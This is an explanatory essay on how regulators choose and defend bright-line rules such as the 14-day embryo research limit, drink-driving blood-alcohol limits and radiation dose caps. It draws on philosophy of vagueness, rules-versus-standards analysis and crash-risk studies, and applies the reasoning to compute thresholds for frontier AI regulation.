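# Choosing and Defending Bright Lines Under Moral Uncertainty: Embryo Research, Radiation, Drink-Driving and AI

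## What a bright line is and what makes one defensible

A bright line is a rule that depends on a clear, checkable fact and leaves little to judgement. Speed limits, voting ages and filing deadlines are familiar examples. Regulators often have to draw such a line across something that changes gradually, and the result can look strange. Nothing morally decisive happens to a human embryo between its fourteenth day and its fifteenth, and no driver goes from safe to dangerous between 79 and 81 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Yet a British scientist who keeps the embryo for the extra day breaks the law, and so does a driver at 81 milligrams where the limit is 80.

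Three long-standing limits show how regulators have drawn bright lines. Since 1990, British law has banned research on human embryos beyond 14 days of development, a limit that many other countries have adopted, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. People who disagree about what an embryo is have had to live under the same limit. Drink-driving laws limit the concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood or breath. The harm is plain and countable, but the number still differs from country to country. Radiation regulators cap the dose that a worker or a member of the public may receive in a year. They assume that risk rises with dose from zero, so the cap cannot mark the point at which harm begins.

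AI systems also become more capable and more autonomous by degrees. Their autonomy is how much they can do, and have permission to do, without human help or approval. Some people want red lines for these systems, meaning bright lines that mark what nobody may do or build, either at all or without special permission.

### The heap

The oldest version of the difficulty is the paradox of the heap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC (*soros* is Greek for heap). One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap, even though each step seems plausible.

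The heap argument has two premises. The first is that one grain does not make a heap, and the second is that if n grains do not make a heap, n + 1 grains do not either. It concludes that no number of grains makes a heap. The same argument can be made about any term if cases can be lined up along the dimension that decides whether the term applies, so that neighbouring cases hardly differ but the term is true of the first case and false of the last. "Fit to drive" is one such term, with blood alcohol as the dimension, and "too early in development to count morally" is another, with age in days as the dimension.

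The argument from small steps also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and if taking one away never matters, a single grain is a heap too. Similarly, if one day never matters in embryo research, the limit can be moved later indefinitely, but it can also be moved back to fertilisation a day at a time. Because the same reasoning leads to both conclusions, it gives regulators no reason to accept either.

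Some cases are clear despite the paradox. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line*, a textbook chapter, uses baldness as an example: no precise line separates bald people from everyone else, but Patrick Stewart is bald and Conan O'Brien is not. Similarly, we can doubt whether a driver at 79 milligrams is too drunk to drive without doubting that a driver at 300 is.

Philosophers disagree about borderline cases. Epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists but that we cannot find out where it is. Supervaluationists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, count a statement as true only if it is true on every admissible way of making the vague word precise, which leaves borderline statements neither true nor false. A lawmaker probably doesn't need to take sides. If the epistemicists are right, a limit of 80 almost certainly misses the real boundary of "unfit to drive", and no one will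 ever know by how much. If the supervaluationists are right, 80 is one admissible choice among many. Neither theory determines which number to choose, though both allow absurd ones to be ruled out.

The chapter *Vagueness in Law* (2016) argues that the difficulty comes from the continuity of the things being divided. Vague words, it says, let speakers avoid drawing sharp boundaries, and the trouble starts when a court has to separate two nearly identical cases. That seems right for alcohol. "Milligrams per 100 millilitres" is a precise measure, but the problem remains because the risk rises smoothly. Alcohol also differs from the heap, because an extra milligram does do a little harm, much as each chocolate adds a little to the weight of a dieter who tells himself that one more makes no difference.

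### Rules, standards and proxies

One way to avoid choosing a number is to write a standard, which names a goal and leaves its application to case-by-case judgement. "Don't stay out too late" is a standard, whereas "be home by ten" is a rule. British traffic law contains both. In vLex's *Road Traffic Act 1988, sections 3A to 11*, a person counts as unfit to drive if their "ability to drive properly is for the time being impaired", which someone has to judge. The next section sets a numerical limit, making it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, 35 micrograms in 100 millilitres of breath, or 107 milligrams in 100 millilitres of urine.

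*Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* presents the argument that a standard using a word like "reasonable" may show more respect for people's intelligence than a number does, and the counterargument that a citizen and a police officer may apply the same word differently.

A rule with a number in it nearly always relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule's makers care about. A fairground ride operator cares whether the harness will hold a child, but he measures height because checking it against a painted board takes two seconds. A minimum height will sometimes exclude a short, sturdy twelve-year-old whom the harness would have held. This error is called over-inclusion, which means that the rule forbids a harmless case. The rule will also occasionally admit a tall, thin child who can slip out. This is under-inclusion, the failure to forbid a harmful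 case. Raising the minimum height reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion, so the operator needs a better proxy to reduce both at once.

The embryo limit uses a number of days as a proxy for a biological event. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence can authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the band of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Embryos do not all reach this stage at the same hour, so the Act also treats the streak as having appeared no later than the end of 14 days, counted from the day the gametes (egg and sperm) are mixed and excluding any time in storage. An embryo that develops slowly gets no extra time, but an inspector can enforce the outer limit from a laboratory's records without using a microscope.

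### Two senses of "arbitrary"

People on the wrong side of a cutoff tend to call it arbitrary. They may mean that the number is no better justified than those near it, or that there was no good reason to set a number at all. The second objection is much more damaging.

A British benefits case shows how a proxy can fail to match what it stands for. Joanne Reynolds, who was unemployed and under 25, received £41.35 a week, while a claimant aged 25 would have received £52.20. She argued before the House of Lords, then the highest British court, that this was unlawful discrimination. The 2005 judgment is in BAILII, a free database of case law. The government answered that people under 25 spend less because they more often live with parents or share housing, and that they earn less when they work. Age was therefore a proxy for living costs, among other things. The rule was over-inclusive in Ms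 Reynolds's case because she kept a household of her own.

Her counsel suggested that a better proxy would be whether the claimant was a householder. The government had used that test in an earlier version of the regulations but dropped it as very difficult to operate, because it was based on a standard family with a father at its head. When friends share a flat, for example, there is no reason to call one of them the householder.

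He also argued that nothing relevant changes overnight when someone turns 25. Lord Hoffmann replied, "That is true, but a line must be drawn somewhere", and said the line was justified by "the need for legal certainty and a workable rule". In his view, it was enough that the line reflected a difference between the substantial majority of people on either side, and Ms Reynolds lost.

This is a good defence of having an age limit, but hardly one of setting it at 25. If living costs rise steadily with age, the older group will have higher costs on average wherever the line is drawn, so 23, 25 and 28 all meet Lord Hoffmann's condition. That was not a problem for the court, which only had to decide whether ministers and Parliament had acted lawfully, but a regulator drafting a rule has to choose a specific number.

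Kolber argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that law inevitably draws lines, but that the people drawing them often have little or none of the information they need to place them well. For example, jurors may have to decide whether a defendant's recklessness was extreme, which makes the killing murder, or ordinary, which makes it manslaughter. They aren't told where earlier cases fell or what sentence follows. A boundary between murder and manslaughter is sensible, but jurors place it almost blindly. A line can also be placed carefully when there is little reason to have it, as when a club works out to the millimetre how long its members' beards may be.

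### What evidence can settle

Whether more information would help depends on the kind of doubt. Someone looking at a plate of leftover pork may not know whether it has gone off. This is empirical uncertainty, or ignorance of the facts, and a laboratory test could resolve it. She may also be unsure whether eating the pork is wrong, even if she knows everything about how the pig lived and died. No laboratory test could resolve this moral uncertainty, which is not knowing which moral view is right even when the facts are agreed.

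Of the three limits, radiation involves the most doubt of the first kind and embryo research the most of the second. Drink-driving limits are largely an empirical matter, but they also depend on a value judgement. In July 2026 Singapore's home affairs ministry proposed cutting the blood alcohol limit from 80 milligrams to 30, according to *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed* (Sun, 2026). The British government planned to lower the limit in England and Wales from the same 80 to 50, the Scottish figure, with a reported 20 for new drivers, according to *Road Safety Strategy plans to reduce drink-drive limit* (Institute of Alcohol Studies, 2026). Alcohol presumably affects drivers in much the same way in both places, though differences in roads and policing may account for some of the gap. But even a well-measured curve relating blood alcohol to crashes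 cannot establish how many crashes are acceptable, so someone has to decide how much risk to other people is justified by letting drivers have a drink with dinner.

### Five tests

There is no agreed checklist for a defensible bright line. The following five tests are this reference's own working list, and they can conflict.

1. The line tracks something that matters.
2. People can check which side of it a case falls on.
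3. Its defenders can justify its exact place against the nearest alternatives.
4. People who disagree morally can each accept it for some reason.
5. Only a known procedure can change it.

The first test requires only a reliable connection. Three primitive layers form in the embryo at about fourteen days, and people also believe that an embryo can no longer split into identical twins after this point, as the Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* records. The fourteen-day limit can pass the test even if neither event falls exactly on the last permitted day. It would fail if it had no link to any such event, however easy it was to enforce.

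The person bound by a bright line needs to be able to tell beforehand whether an act would cross it, and an official needs to be able to tell afterwards whether it did. American courts insist that people be able to tell beforehand. They sometimes strike down criminal statutes too vague to give an ordinary person fair notice of what is forbidden, under a doctrine that McCarl, in *Incoherent and Indefensible*, criticises as a conceptual thicket. A blood alcohol limit works well for officials but rather badly for drivers, who cannot measure their own blood alcohol as they leave a restaurant, so newspapers translate the limit into drinks. *Lower alcohol limits to curb drink driving will start on March 1* (Chua, 2026) reports on Singapore's lower limits, which start on 1 March 2027, and includes a warning that two glasses of wine may be enough to break the new law.

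Very few lines would survive the third test if it meant defending day 14 against day 13. It is more reasonable to defend a line against alternatives that somebody actually proposes, and for embryos there are now several. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, writes that no one has come up with a generally satisfactory limit, and suggests basing it on the needs of research. Embryos grown in the laboratory are crucial during the first four or five weeks, when miscarried or aborted ones are very hard to obtain. This approach includes a reason to stop, since the need weakens once other material becomes available, but it doesn't settle whether to stop at four weeks or five. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30 days in December 2026, partly so that researchers could study the closing of the neural tube, from which the brain and spinal cord develop. Even a good reason usually supports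 a range of limits, and the exact number has to be chosen on some other basis, perhaps only that one value stands out and people expect each other to settle on it.

A line passes the fourth test if people agree on it, even if they disagree about why. One person may accept the 14-day limit because they think an embryo that could still become two is not yet an individual. Another may accept it because they think embryos have some value from the start, enough to require a limit but not enough to rule out research. Someone who believes that full human rights begin at fertilisation has no such reason to accept any research, and can at most prefer a 14-day limit to a later one or to none. That preference is a weaker form of acceptance, and a regulator should not count it as agreement.

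A line can pass the last test without being permanent. In Britain, a minister can change the drink-driving limit by regulations. Moving the embryo limit is harder because it requires changing the Act. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates embryo research, has recommended doing so in its advice to the government. Anyone can see when either route has been used. A limit fails the test if officials quietly stop enforcing it or reinterpret it until it no longer forbids anything.

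These tests can conflict. Householder status would have tracked living costs better than age did, but officials could not make it work, so the second test took priority over the first. The third and fourth tests also conflict. An argument that supports one precise number will usually depend on a particular moral theory and persuade few people who reject that theory, while looser reasons attract more supporters but justify the exact number less well. And a procedure slow enough to protect a limit from temporary pressure will also delay, perhaps for years, changes based on better evidence about what the limit was meant to track.

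## Deciding between a sharp cutoff and case-by-case judgement

A regulator has to decide whether to set a numerical limit before deciding what that limit should be. The alternative is a standard such as "drive at a safe speed". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice in terms of cost, asking who has to work out what a law requires, and when.

Lawmakers who write a rule decide in advance what the law requires. For a speed limit, they study roads and crashes, settle on 60 miles an hour and publish the number. If they write a standard instead, such as a requirement to drive at a safe speed, each driver has to judge what speed is safe, and a court may have to judge it again afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write than standards, but less to interpret and apply. Lawmakers write a rule only once, so the extra work matters less as cases accumulate, provided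 the cases are alike enough for one answer to fit most of them. Standards are better suited to rare or varied cases, because a rule would require lawmakers to answer questions that may never come up.

Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard that gets its content only after they act. A haulage firm can plan its routes around a limit of nine hours at the wheel. If the law instead banned "driving while dangerously tired", the firm would have to guess how a court might rule, or pay a lawyer for advice.

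Rules are less crude than their reputation suggests. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A speed limit can vary with the road, the vehicle and the weather and still be a rule, and a court can apply "safe speed" crudely by looking at only one or two facts. Some over-inclusion comes from keeping a rule short. Lawmakers can reduce it by writing a longer rule, but a longer rule takes more work to write and read.

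### A worked example

Invented figures can illustrate how these costs trade off. Suppose a rule costs £5 million to write and £100 per case to apply, and gives the wrong result in 10% of cases. A standard costs almost nothing to write but £2,000 per case to apply, and gives the wrong result in 5% of cases. Each wrong result costs £10,000, whether it forbids something harmless or allows something harmful.

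Excluding the cost of writing it, the rule costs £1,100 per case: £100 to apply it, plus a 10% chance of losing £10,000. The standard costs £2,500 per case, so the rule saves £1,400 each time and recovers its writing cost after about 3,570 cases. That takes less than five months at 10,000 cases a year, but almost 180 years at 20 cases a year.

At 10,000 cases the rule is the better choice, even though it leads to 1,000 mistakes a year and the standard would lead to 500. Applying the standard would cost an extra £19 million, and avoiding the 500 extra mistakes is worth only £5 million.

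The answer changes when mistakes are very expensive. Suppose there are 20 cases and each error costs £100 million. The rule produces two errors on average and the standard one, so the standard is about £105 million cheaper. But if pressure to say yes raises the error rate of the people applying the standard from 5% to 15%, they make three errors on average, and the rule is about £95 million cheaper. The table gives the totals for the first year, including the cost of writing the rule.

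| Cases | Cost of one error | Error rate of the standard | Total under the rule | Total under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £10,000 | 5% | £16 million | £25 million |
| 20 | £10,000 | 5% | £5.02 million | £50,000 |
| 20 | £100 million | 5% | £205 million | £100 million |
| 20 | £100 million | 15% | £205 million | £300 million |

When errors are this serious, the number of cases hardly matters. The rule is the better choice once the standard's error rate passes about 10.2%, which is only slightly above the rule's own. At 15%, the rule would be slightly better even for a single case. The choice then depends on which method makes fewer serious mistakes, and the cost of drafting matters little.

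### Few cases and high stakes

Frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, are few. One way to count them is by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. For the lower threshold of 10²⁵, which the EU's AI Act uses, its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 and its high estimate was 306. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ in one count. Even 306 is less than a tenth of the number of cases needed to make the rule in the example worthwhile when errors do little harm.

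The number of qualifying models is growing, and Epoch AI warns that regulators using a compute threshold will have to either cope with many of them or keep raising the threshold. This growth strengthens the argument from frequency a little, and the argument may be stronger still if each model needs several decisions, for instance on training, release and later changes. But for now frequency is a weak reason to prefer a bright line for frontier AI, and the case for one rests mainly on pressure and bias.

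When a company that has spent heavily on an AI model asks officials to find it safe enough, refusing would immediately and visibly delay the product, anger investors and perhaps let a foreign rival get ahead. The harm from approving it may come later or never, and may be hard to trace back to the officials. The company also knows its costs and its model better than they do, so it can exaggerate how much a safeguard would cost. All this makes officials more likely to approve a model they should refuse. A fixed line gives them a reason to refuse that does not depend on winning an argument with the company's experts.

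Companies can also raise a rule's error rate by lobbying the people who write it, and they may get the cutoff set too high to matter. But they have to lobby before the case arises, usually in public, and for a cutoff that will bind their competitors too. How much protection this gives is an empirical question. The 15% in the example is an assumption, and a regulator with secure funding and independent experts might stay well below 10%.

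*From Principles to Rules* (2024) instead recommends that policymakers start by requiring frontier developers to follow high-level principles, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and probably move towards rules over time. It argues that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while principles suit a regulator who is still unsure which behaviour would serve the goal. This is a serious objection to detailed rules about how to make a model safe, since a regulator who doesn't know which safety measures work can't list them. It has less force against a few prohibitions on outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid, and the paper accepts that lawmakers could already write some requirements as rules. The plan also depends on capable overseers, and the paper urges governments to build regulatory capacity urgently, which suggests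 that regulators would have the most demanding work when they are least ready for it.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

Choosing a cutoff doesn't settle what should happen to someone who crosses it. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, Kolber (2016) objects that legal consequences often jump when they ought to rise gradually. He calls a law smooth if gradual changes in an input gradually change the legal consequence, like a dimmer switch, and bumpy if a small change sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a dramatic one, like a light switch. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. A dealer 100 feet away faces the same increase as one 900 feet away, while a dealer 1,001 feet away faces none.

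The distinction between bumpy and smooth laws is separate from the one between rules and standards. A speed limit with a flat $100 fine is a bumpy rule. Charging $10 for each mile per hour over the limit makes it much smoother. A ban on "unsafe speed" is a standard, which can also carry either a flat fine or one that rises with the danger. A regulator can therefore keep a clear numerical limit and still avoid a drastic penalty for someone just over it.

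Kolber points out that if the law's response rises smoothly, a line in slightly the wrong place produces a response that is only slightly wrong. In the worked example, this would lower the cost of each error without changing how often errors happen. If an error cost £1,000 instead of £10,000, the expected loss from errors under the rule would fall from £1,000 to £100 per case. A smoother rule would then be worth having if the finer measurement it needs added less than £900 per case.

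The law has sometimes moved from a sharp cutoff towards case-by-case judgement. Many jurisdictions once refused any compensation to accident victims whose own carelessness had contributed even slightly to their injuries. Most now use some form of comparative negligence, which in its pure version reduces the payment in proportion to the victim's share of the blame. A victim who loses £100,000 and is 5% responsible gets £95,000 under the pure version but would have got nothing under the old rule.

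Kolber accepts that smoothing has drawbacks. Deciding whether someone crossed a line is usually easier than deciding how far past it they went. If criminal law were purely smooth, and simply punished every culpable act in proportion to its culpability, people would also not know in advance what was forbidden. Fixed minimum and maximum sentences arguably give better notice of the likely penalty, but he doubts how much this matters, since a system with more accurate punishments might be a better guide to behaviour overall.

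Equal treatment and limits on official discretion are stronger reasons for keeping some bumps. A judge free to choose any sentence from zero to twenty years can match it closely to the offence, but two judges may treat the same offence very differently, and racial or other biases can affect both. Kolber concedes that bumpy features which restrict judges may sometimes make sentences more accurate, and that reducing errors is the whole purpose of smoothing. He is right, though, that many bumps can't be justified this way. For example, courts generally give prisoners no credit for time spent under home confinement before trial. One day's credit for every ten would be smoother and would require hardly any extra discretion.

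Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, accepts that smoothness is preferable but finds serious obstacles to achieving it, partly because people can dispute how the law classifies the things it responds to. This matters in Kolber's own example, where two equally drunk drivers swerve along the same route but only one meets a skateboarder and kills him. The drivers deserve the same sentence if punishment should rise with culpability alone, but not if it should also rise with harm, and smoothness cannot settle which view is right.

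A gradually rising penalty is also a poor fit for a red line, which is meant to prevent something altogether. Such a penalty works rather like a price, and a rich enough company can pay it. Each step also costs only a little more than the one before, so, as in the heap argument, the company never reaches a point where stopping is clearly better than going slightly further. A gradual penalty seems right where harm rises gradually and people can repair or compensate for it, as with most speeding.

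### Mixed forms

Regulators often combine a numerical limit with case-by-case judgement. Three combinations are especially useful: graded tiers, a presumption that someone can rebut, and a hard ceiling with judgement below it.

Graded tiers replace one large jump in requirements with several small ones. A company might have to report a model above one threshold, test it above the next and get a licence above a third. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a simple version, using a compute threshold as an initial filter to identify models that need further oversight and evaluation. Crossing that threshold leads only to closer scrutiny, so a harmless model above it may be tested unnecessarily but is not banned. A regulator can therefore set the first threshold fairly low, but shouldn't set it too low. The same paper warns that a threshold below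 the level of the leading models, though the most cautious choice, may create unnecessary burdens. Tiers also leave the regulator with more thresholds to defend and companies with more thresholds to stay just below.

Under a rebuttable presumption, a numerical limit applies unless someone proves that it gives the wrong answer in a particular case. The British embryo limit is similar but allows no rebuttal, so a researcher cannot keep an embryo past day 14 by showing that it still has no primitive streak. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, but the developer may try to show that, exceptionally, the model does not pose a systemic risk.

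A presumption decides most cases cheaply and spends money on the doubtful ones. In the example with 10,000 cases, the rule gets 1,000 of them wrong. If 1,000 people contest their results at £2,000 each, and this corrects 400 of the errors, the hearings cost £2 million and save £4 million. A presumption also gives the people who know most about a case a reason to produce evidence, but only when it helps them, so it mainly corrects cases that the rule wrongly includes. No developer just below a threshold will volunteer that its model is more dangerous than its measurement indicates, so the regulator needs the power to bring such models under the rule.

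Presumptions work less well when cases are few and the stakes are high. A motorist facing a small fine may not bother to contest it, but a company with a billion-pound model almost certainly will. If every developer above the threshold contests, officials have to judge every case under the same pressure the threshold was meant to relieve. Putting the burden of proof on the developer and requiring officials to publish their reasons both help, but the presumption is then similar to a standard.

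A hard ceiling with judgement below it withstands this pressure better, because judgement can add restrictions but nobody has the power to grant an exception. British drink-driving law has this structure, since a driver below the numerical limit can still be guilty of driving while unfit. Likewise, radiation regulators combine dose limits with a duty to reduce doses below them, and embryo researchers in Britain need a licence for each project even when they will stop before day 14.

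A legal ceiling will block some work that should be allowed, since even a developer with excellent evidence cannot exceed it until the law changes. This is easier to justify when wrongly exceeding the ceiling could do irreversible harm and waiting would mostly mean losing time and money. People may also come to treat everything under the ceiling as safe, as drivers do when they count drinks up to the limit. Protection below the ceiling then depends on whether officials use their judgement, and companies can pressure them over those decisions too.

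## Choosing what to measure: blood-alcohol limits for drivers

Until 1967 Britain had no numerical blood-alcohol limit for drivers. Prosecutors had to prove that drink had affected the driver's control of the vehicle, and they relied largely on a police doctor who smelled the suspect's breath, watched him walk and listened to him talk. This examination was unreliable, because an experienced drinker could hide the signs for a few minutes and a sober driver who had just crashed might sway and slur his speech.

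The Road Safety Act 1967 created an offence based on the driver's blood-alcohol level, regardless of how the driver looked. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026) explains that the Act made it illegal to drive with more than 80 milligrams (mg) of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, or to refuse a specimen for a laboratory test without a reasonable excuse. Without a penalty for refusing, drunk drivers could have avoided the test.

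The vaguer offence of driving while unfit still exists, and conviction rates give some idea of what a numerical limit added. In 2023 courts convicted 96% of defendants prosecuted for exceeding a drink or drug limit and 88% of those prosecuted for other drink- and drug-driving offences, according to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026). Prosecutors may bring different sorts of case under each offence, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

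Lawmakers want to prevent deaths and injuries, but blood alcohol is only an indirect measure of that harm. Alcohol has to reach the brain, slow the driver's reactions or impair his judgement, and lead to a crash that hurts somebody. A laboratory can measure only the alcohol in the blood, and police now usually start with a less direct measure, the alcohol in breath. The Transport Act 1981 set a separate breath limit of 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres. This is about equivalent to 80 mg per 100 millilitres of blood, assuming blood holds 2,300 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The ratio varies from person to person, but a driver can't escape conviction by arguing that his is unusual, because breath has its own legal limit.

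Alcohol is strongly linked to impairment, which begins below 80 mg. AAAM (2016), an association of road-injury specialists, reports that by 50 mg (0.05% in American units) most laboratory subjects are significantly worse at seeing, staying alert and processing information than when sober. The consultation paper cites a study in which impairment began at 15 mg. A law against any impairment would therefore have to set its limit near zero.

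### What a blood test leaves out

Two people with the same blood alcohol can drive very differently. Someone who drinks every evening has some tolerance, and may drive better at 80 mg than an occasional drinker does at 50. Age matters too. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *IAS response to Department for Transport consultation* summarises work by Romano and colleagues (2014), who estimated that 80 mg multiplied a driver's risk of dying in a crash by about 7.5 among those aged 35 or over. Among drivers aged 16 to 20, the risk was already 6.5 times higher at 50 mg.

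A blood-alcohol test also cannot detect tiredness. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment*, tested volunteers' hand-eye coordination after they had gone without sleep and after they had been drinking. The volunteers did about as badly after 17 hours awake as they did at 50 mg. A nurse driving home from a night shift may be no safer than a driver convicted under a 50 mg limit.

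Alcohol limits leave a growing gap because they don't cover other drugs. In 2023 toxicologists found impairing drugs in 22% of all drivers who died in crashes in Great Britain, and alcohol in 20%. Britain has also had numerical limits for drugs since 2015, and convictions rose from 4,924 in 2016 to 19,709 in 2024. But the presence of a drug is a much poorer proxy for impairment than a concentration of alcohol. In *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2016) found that drivers with THC, the active ingredient of cannabis, in their bodies had 1.25 times the crash risk of other drivers, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol. That doesn't mean driving while high is safe, because a positive test doesn't show whether the driver was high at the time.

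A roadside test of reactions would measure impairment more directly than a blood-alcohol test does. But it would need a baseline for each driver, since a sober seventy-year-old may react no faster than a tipsy twenty-year-old, and drivers could not tell before leaving home whether they would pass. Regulators have mostly kept alcohol as the measure and adjusted the limit for groups in which the same level means something different. Northern Ireland, for example, plans a limit of 50 for most drivers and 20 for novices and professionals.

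### The risk curve

Robert Borkenstein, a former Indiana police officer who had invented the Breathalyzer, led the study that gave regulators their first good curve relating alcohol to crashes. Over a year from July 1962, his team took breath samples from 5,985 drivers in crashes in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and from 7,590 other drivers stopped at times and places where crashes had happened. In a case-control study like this one, if drivers at a certain alcohol level make up 2% of those who crash but 1% of the passing traffic, they crash at about twice the average rate. Borkenstein and colleagues (1964) estimated that a driver at 60 mg was twice as likely as a sober one to cause a crash, and a driver at 100 mg six or seven times as likely.

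However, the curve had an odd dip. Drivers with a little alcohol in their blood, up to about 40 mg, seemed to crash less often than drivers with none.

Richard Allsop, a British researcher, reanalysed the data in 1966, separating the drivers by how often they drank. Within each group, risk rose with alcohol from the start. The dip came from mixing the groups. In an invented example, rare drinkers crash 10 times per million trips when sober and 12 times at 20 mg, while daily drinkers, who are safer drivers for other reasons, crash 6 times sober and 7 times at 20 mg. Rare drinkers make up 80% of the sober drivers but only 20% of those at 20 mg. Sober drivers then average 9.2 crashes and drivers at 20 mg average 8.0, even though alcohol raises the risk in both groups.

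Later researchers matched their drivers more closely. For *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (2005), Blomberg and colleagues collected data on drivers in 2,871 crashes in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. A week after each crash, they returned to the same spot at the same hour and sampled two comparison drivers. Nearly 98% of the comparison drivers gave a breath specimen, but only 81% of the crash drivers did, counting those who had fled. Drivers who flee are probably drunker than those who stay, so the researchers corrected for the missing drivers to avoid understating the risk from alcohol. They estimated that crash risk was about 1.4 times the sober level at 0.05%, 2.7 times at 0.08%, 4.8 times at 0.10% and 22 times at 0.15%. They found no dip in risk at low alcohol levels. Risk was very slightly higher just above zero, though that difference could be due to chance,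 and clearly higher from 0.04%.

Lacey and colleagues used a similar design in Virginia Beach, Virginia, with more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed and 6,000 others. They found higher risks, 2.07 times the sober risk at 0.05% and 3.93 times at 0.08%. Two careful studies using nearly the same method thus differ by almost half at 0.08%, the legal limit in most American states.

### Why campaigners quote larger figures

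*Evidence to support the asks in our alcohol, drugs and driving consensus*, from the British doctors' association (BMA), puts the risk for drivers at the 80 mg limit at six times the sober level. Campaigners often repeat three figures from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service: at least 3 times the sober level between 20 and 50 mg, at least 6 times between 50 and 80, and 11 times between 80 and 100. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated higher risks at 90 mg, from 11.4 times the sober level for drivers aged 35 and over to 51.9 times for men aged 16 to 20.

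These figures are higher than Blomberg and Lacey's because they describe fatal crashes, and Zador and colleagues counted only single-vehicle ones. Blomberg and Lacey counted crashes of every severity, most of them minor.

| Study | Outcome | At 50 mg | At 80 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues | Any crash | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Lacey and colleagues | Any crash | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |
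| Romano and colleagues, drivers 35 and over | Driver's death | 3.5 times | 7.5 times |
| Romano and colleagues, drivers 16 to 20 | Driver's death | 6.5 times | nearly 20 times |

Alcohol raises the risk of death more than it raises the risk of a crash, partly because people drive differently after drinking. *Traffic Safety* (2004), a textbook, separates the loss of skill from changes in behaviour, such as choosing to drive faster, and warns that crash data cannot show how much each contributes. Alcohol also makes a given impact more likely to kill.

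Counting every crash also understates how much alcohol raises a driver's risk of causing one, because many drivers in collisions did nothing wrong. Suppose a sober driver has, on each trip, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collision and a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by another driver. If drinking quadruples the first chance and doesn't change the second, his total risk rises from two in a million to five in a million, which is 2.5 times as high. A study of single-vehicle crashes, where there is no other driver to blame, would show a fourfold increase.

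The studies also differ in method. The fatal-crash studies generally take their dead drivers from national records and their comparison drivers from a separate roadside survey, so they can't match the two groups by place and hour as Blomberg's team did. Researchers also have to assume a shape for the risk curve. Few drivers in any sample have a blood-alcohol level of exactly 80 mg, so the estimate at that level depends partly on drivers who had drunk much more.

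### Where the numbers came from

None of these curves has a sharp bend that would show where to set the limit. A regulator could get a number by deciding how much extra risk to accept, but it would depend heavily on which study she used. Suppose she will tolerate double the sober risk. Blomberg's curve would give her a limit of about 70 mg and Lacey's about 50. NICE's figures for deaths would put it below 50, and perhaps as low as 20. If she would tolerate four times the sober risk, Lacey's curve would give her 80.

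British ministers had the Grand Rapids results when they set the limit at 80. Risk was plainly rising by that level, so few people could call a driver above it harmless, yet most people could still have a drink or two and drive home. The same wish not to upset motorists led ministers to drop their proposal for random breath tests. Police in Britain can stop any driver at random, but they need a further reason, such as a suspicion of drinking, to demand a test.

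American states began much higher, at 0.15% in the late 1930s, and most later moved to 0.10%. In 2000 Congress passed a law to withhold 2% of certain federal highway funds from any state that had not adopted 0.08% by October 2003, with the penalty rising in steps to 8%. By 2004 every state had passed the limit. Legislators who had resisted it for years changed their position because of the threatened loss of funds, not because of new evidence about alcohol.

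The European Commission recommended a maximum of 50 in 2001, but Britain did not adopt it. In an answer published in Hansard (2007), the record of Parliament, a minister said the government could not consider the limit separately from other measures against drink-driving. By then Norway and Sweden had lowered their limits to 20. Singapore's parliament passed a law in August 2026 cutting its limit to 30, as CNA's *Law passed to lower drink-driving limits, impose harsher penalties for dangerous driving* (2026) reports. The country's road deaths had reached a ten-year high of 149 in 2025.

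The evidence could not settle exactly where to set the limit, so lawmakers relied heavily on round numbers and their neighbours' choices. This is not a serious fault in a limit, as long as nobody mistakes 80 or 50 for a biological threshold.

### What happened when limits fell

The best evidence on the effect of a new limit would come from places that changed only the limit, but there are hardly any. Britain introduced its limit in 1967 together with the breathalyser and a great deal of publicity, and deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights at first fell by about two-thirds. H. Laurence Ross, an American sociologist who studied the 1967 Act in 1973, found that the effect then faded. He attributed this to drivers gradually learning how unlikely they were to be tested.

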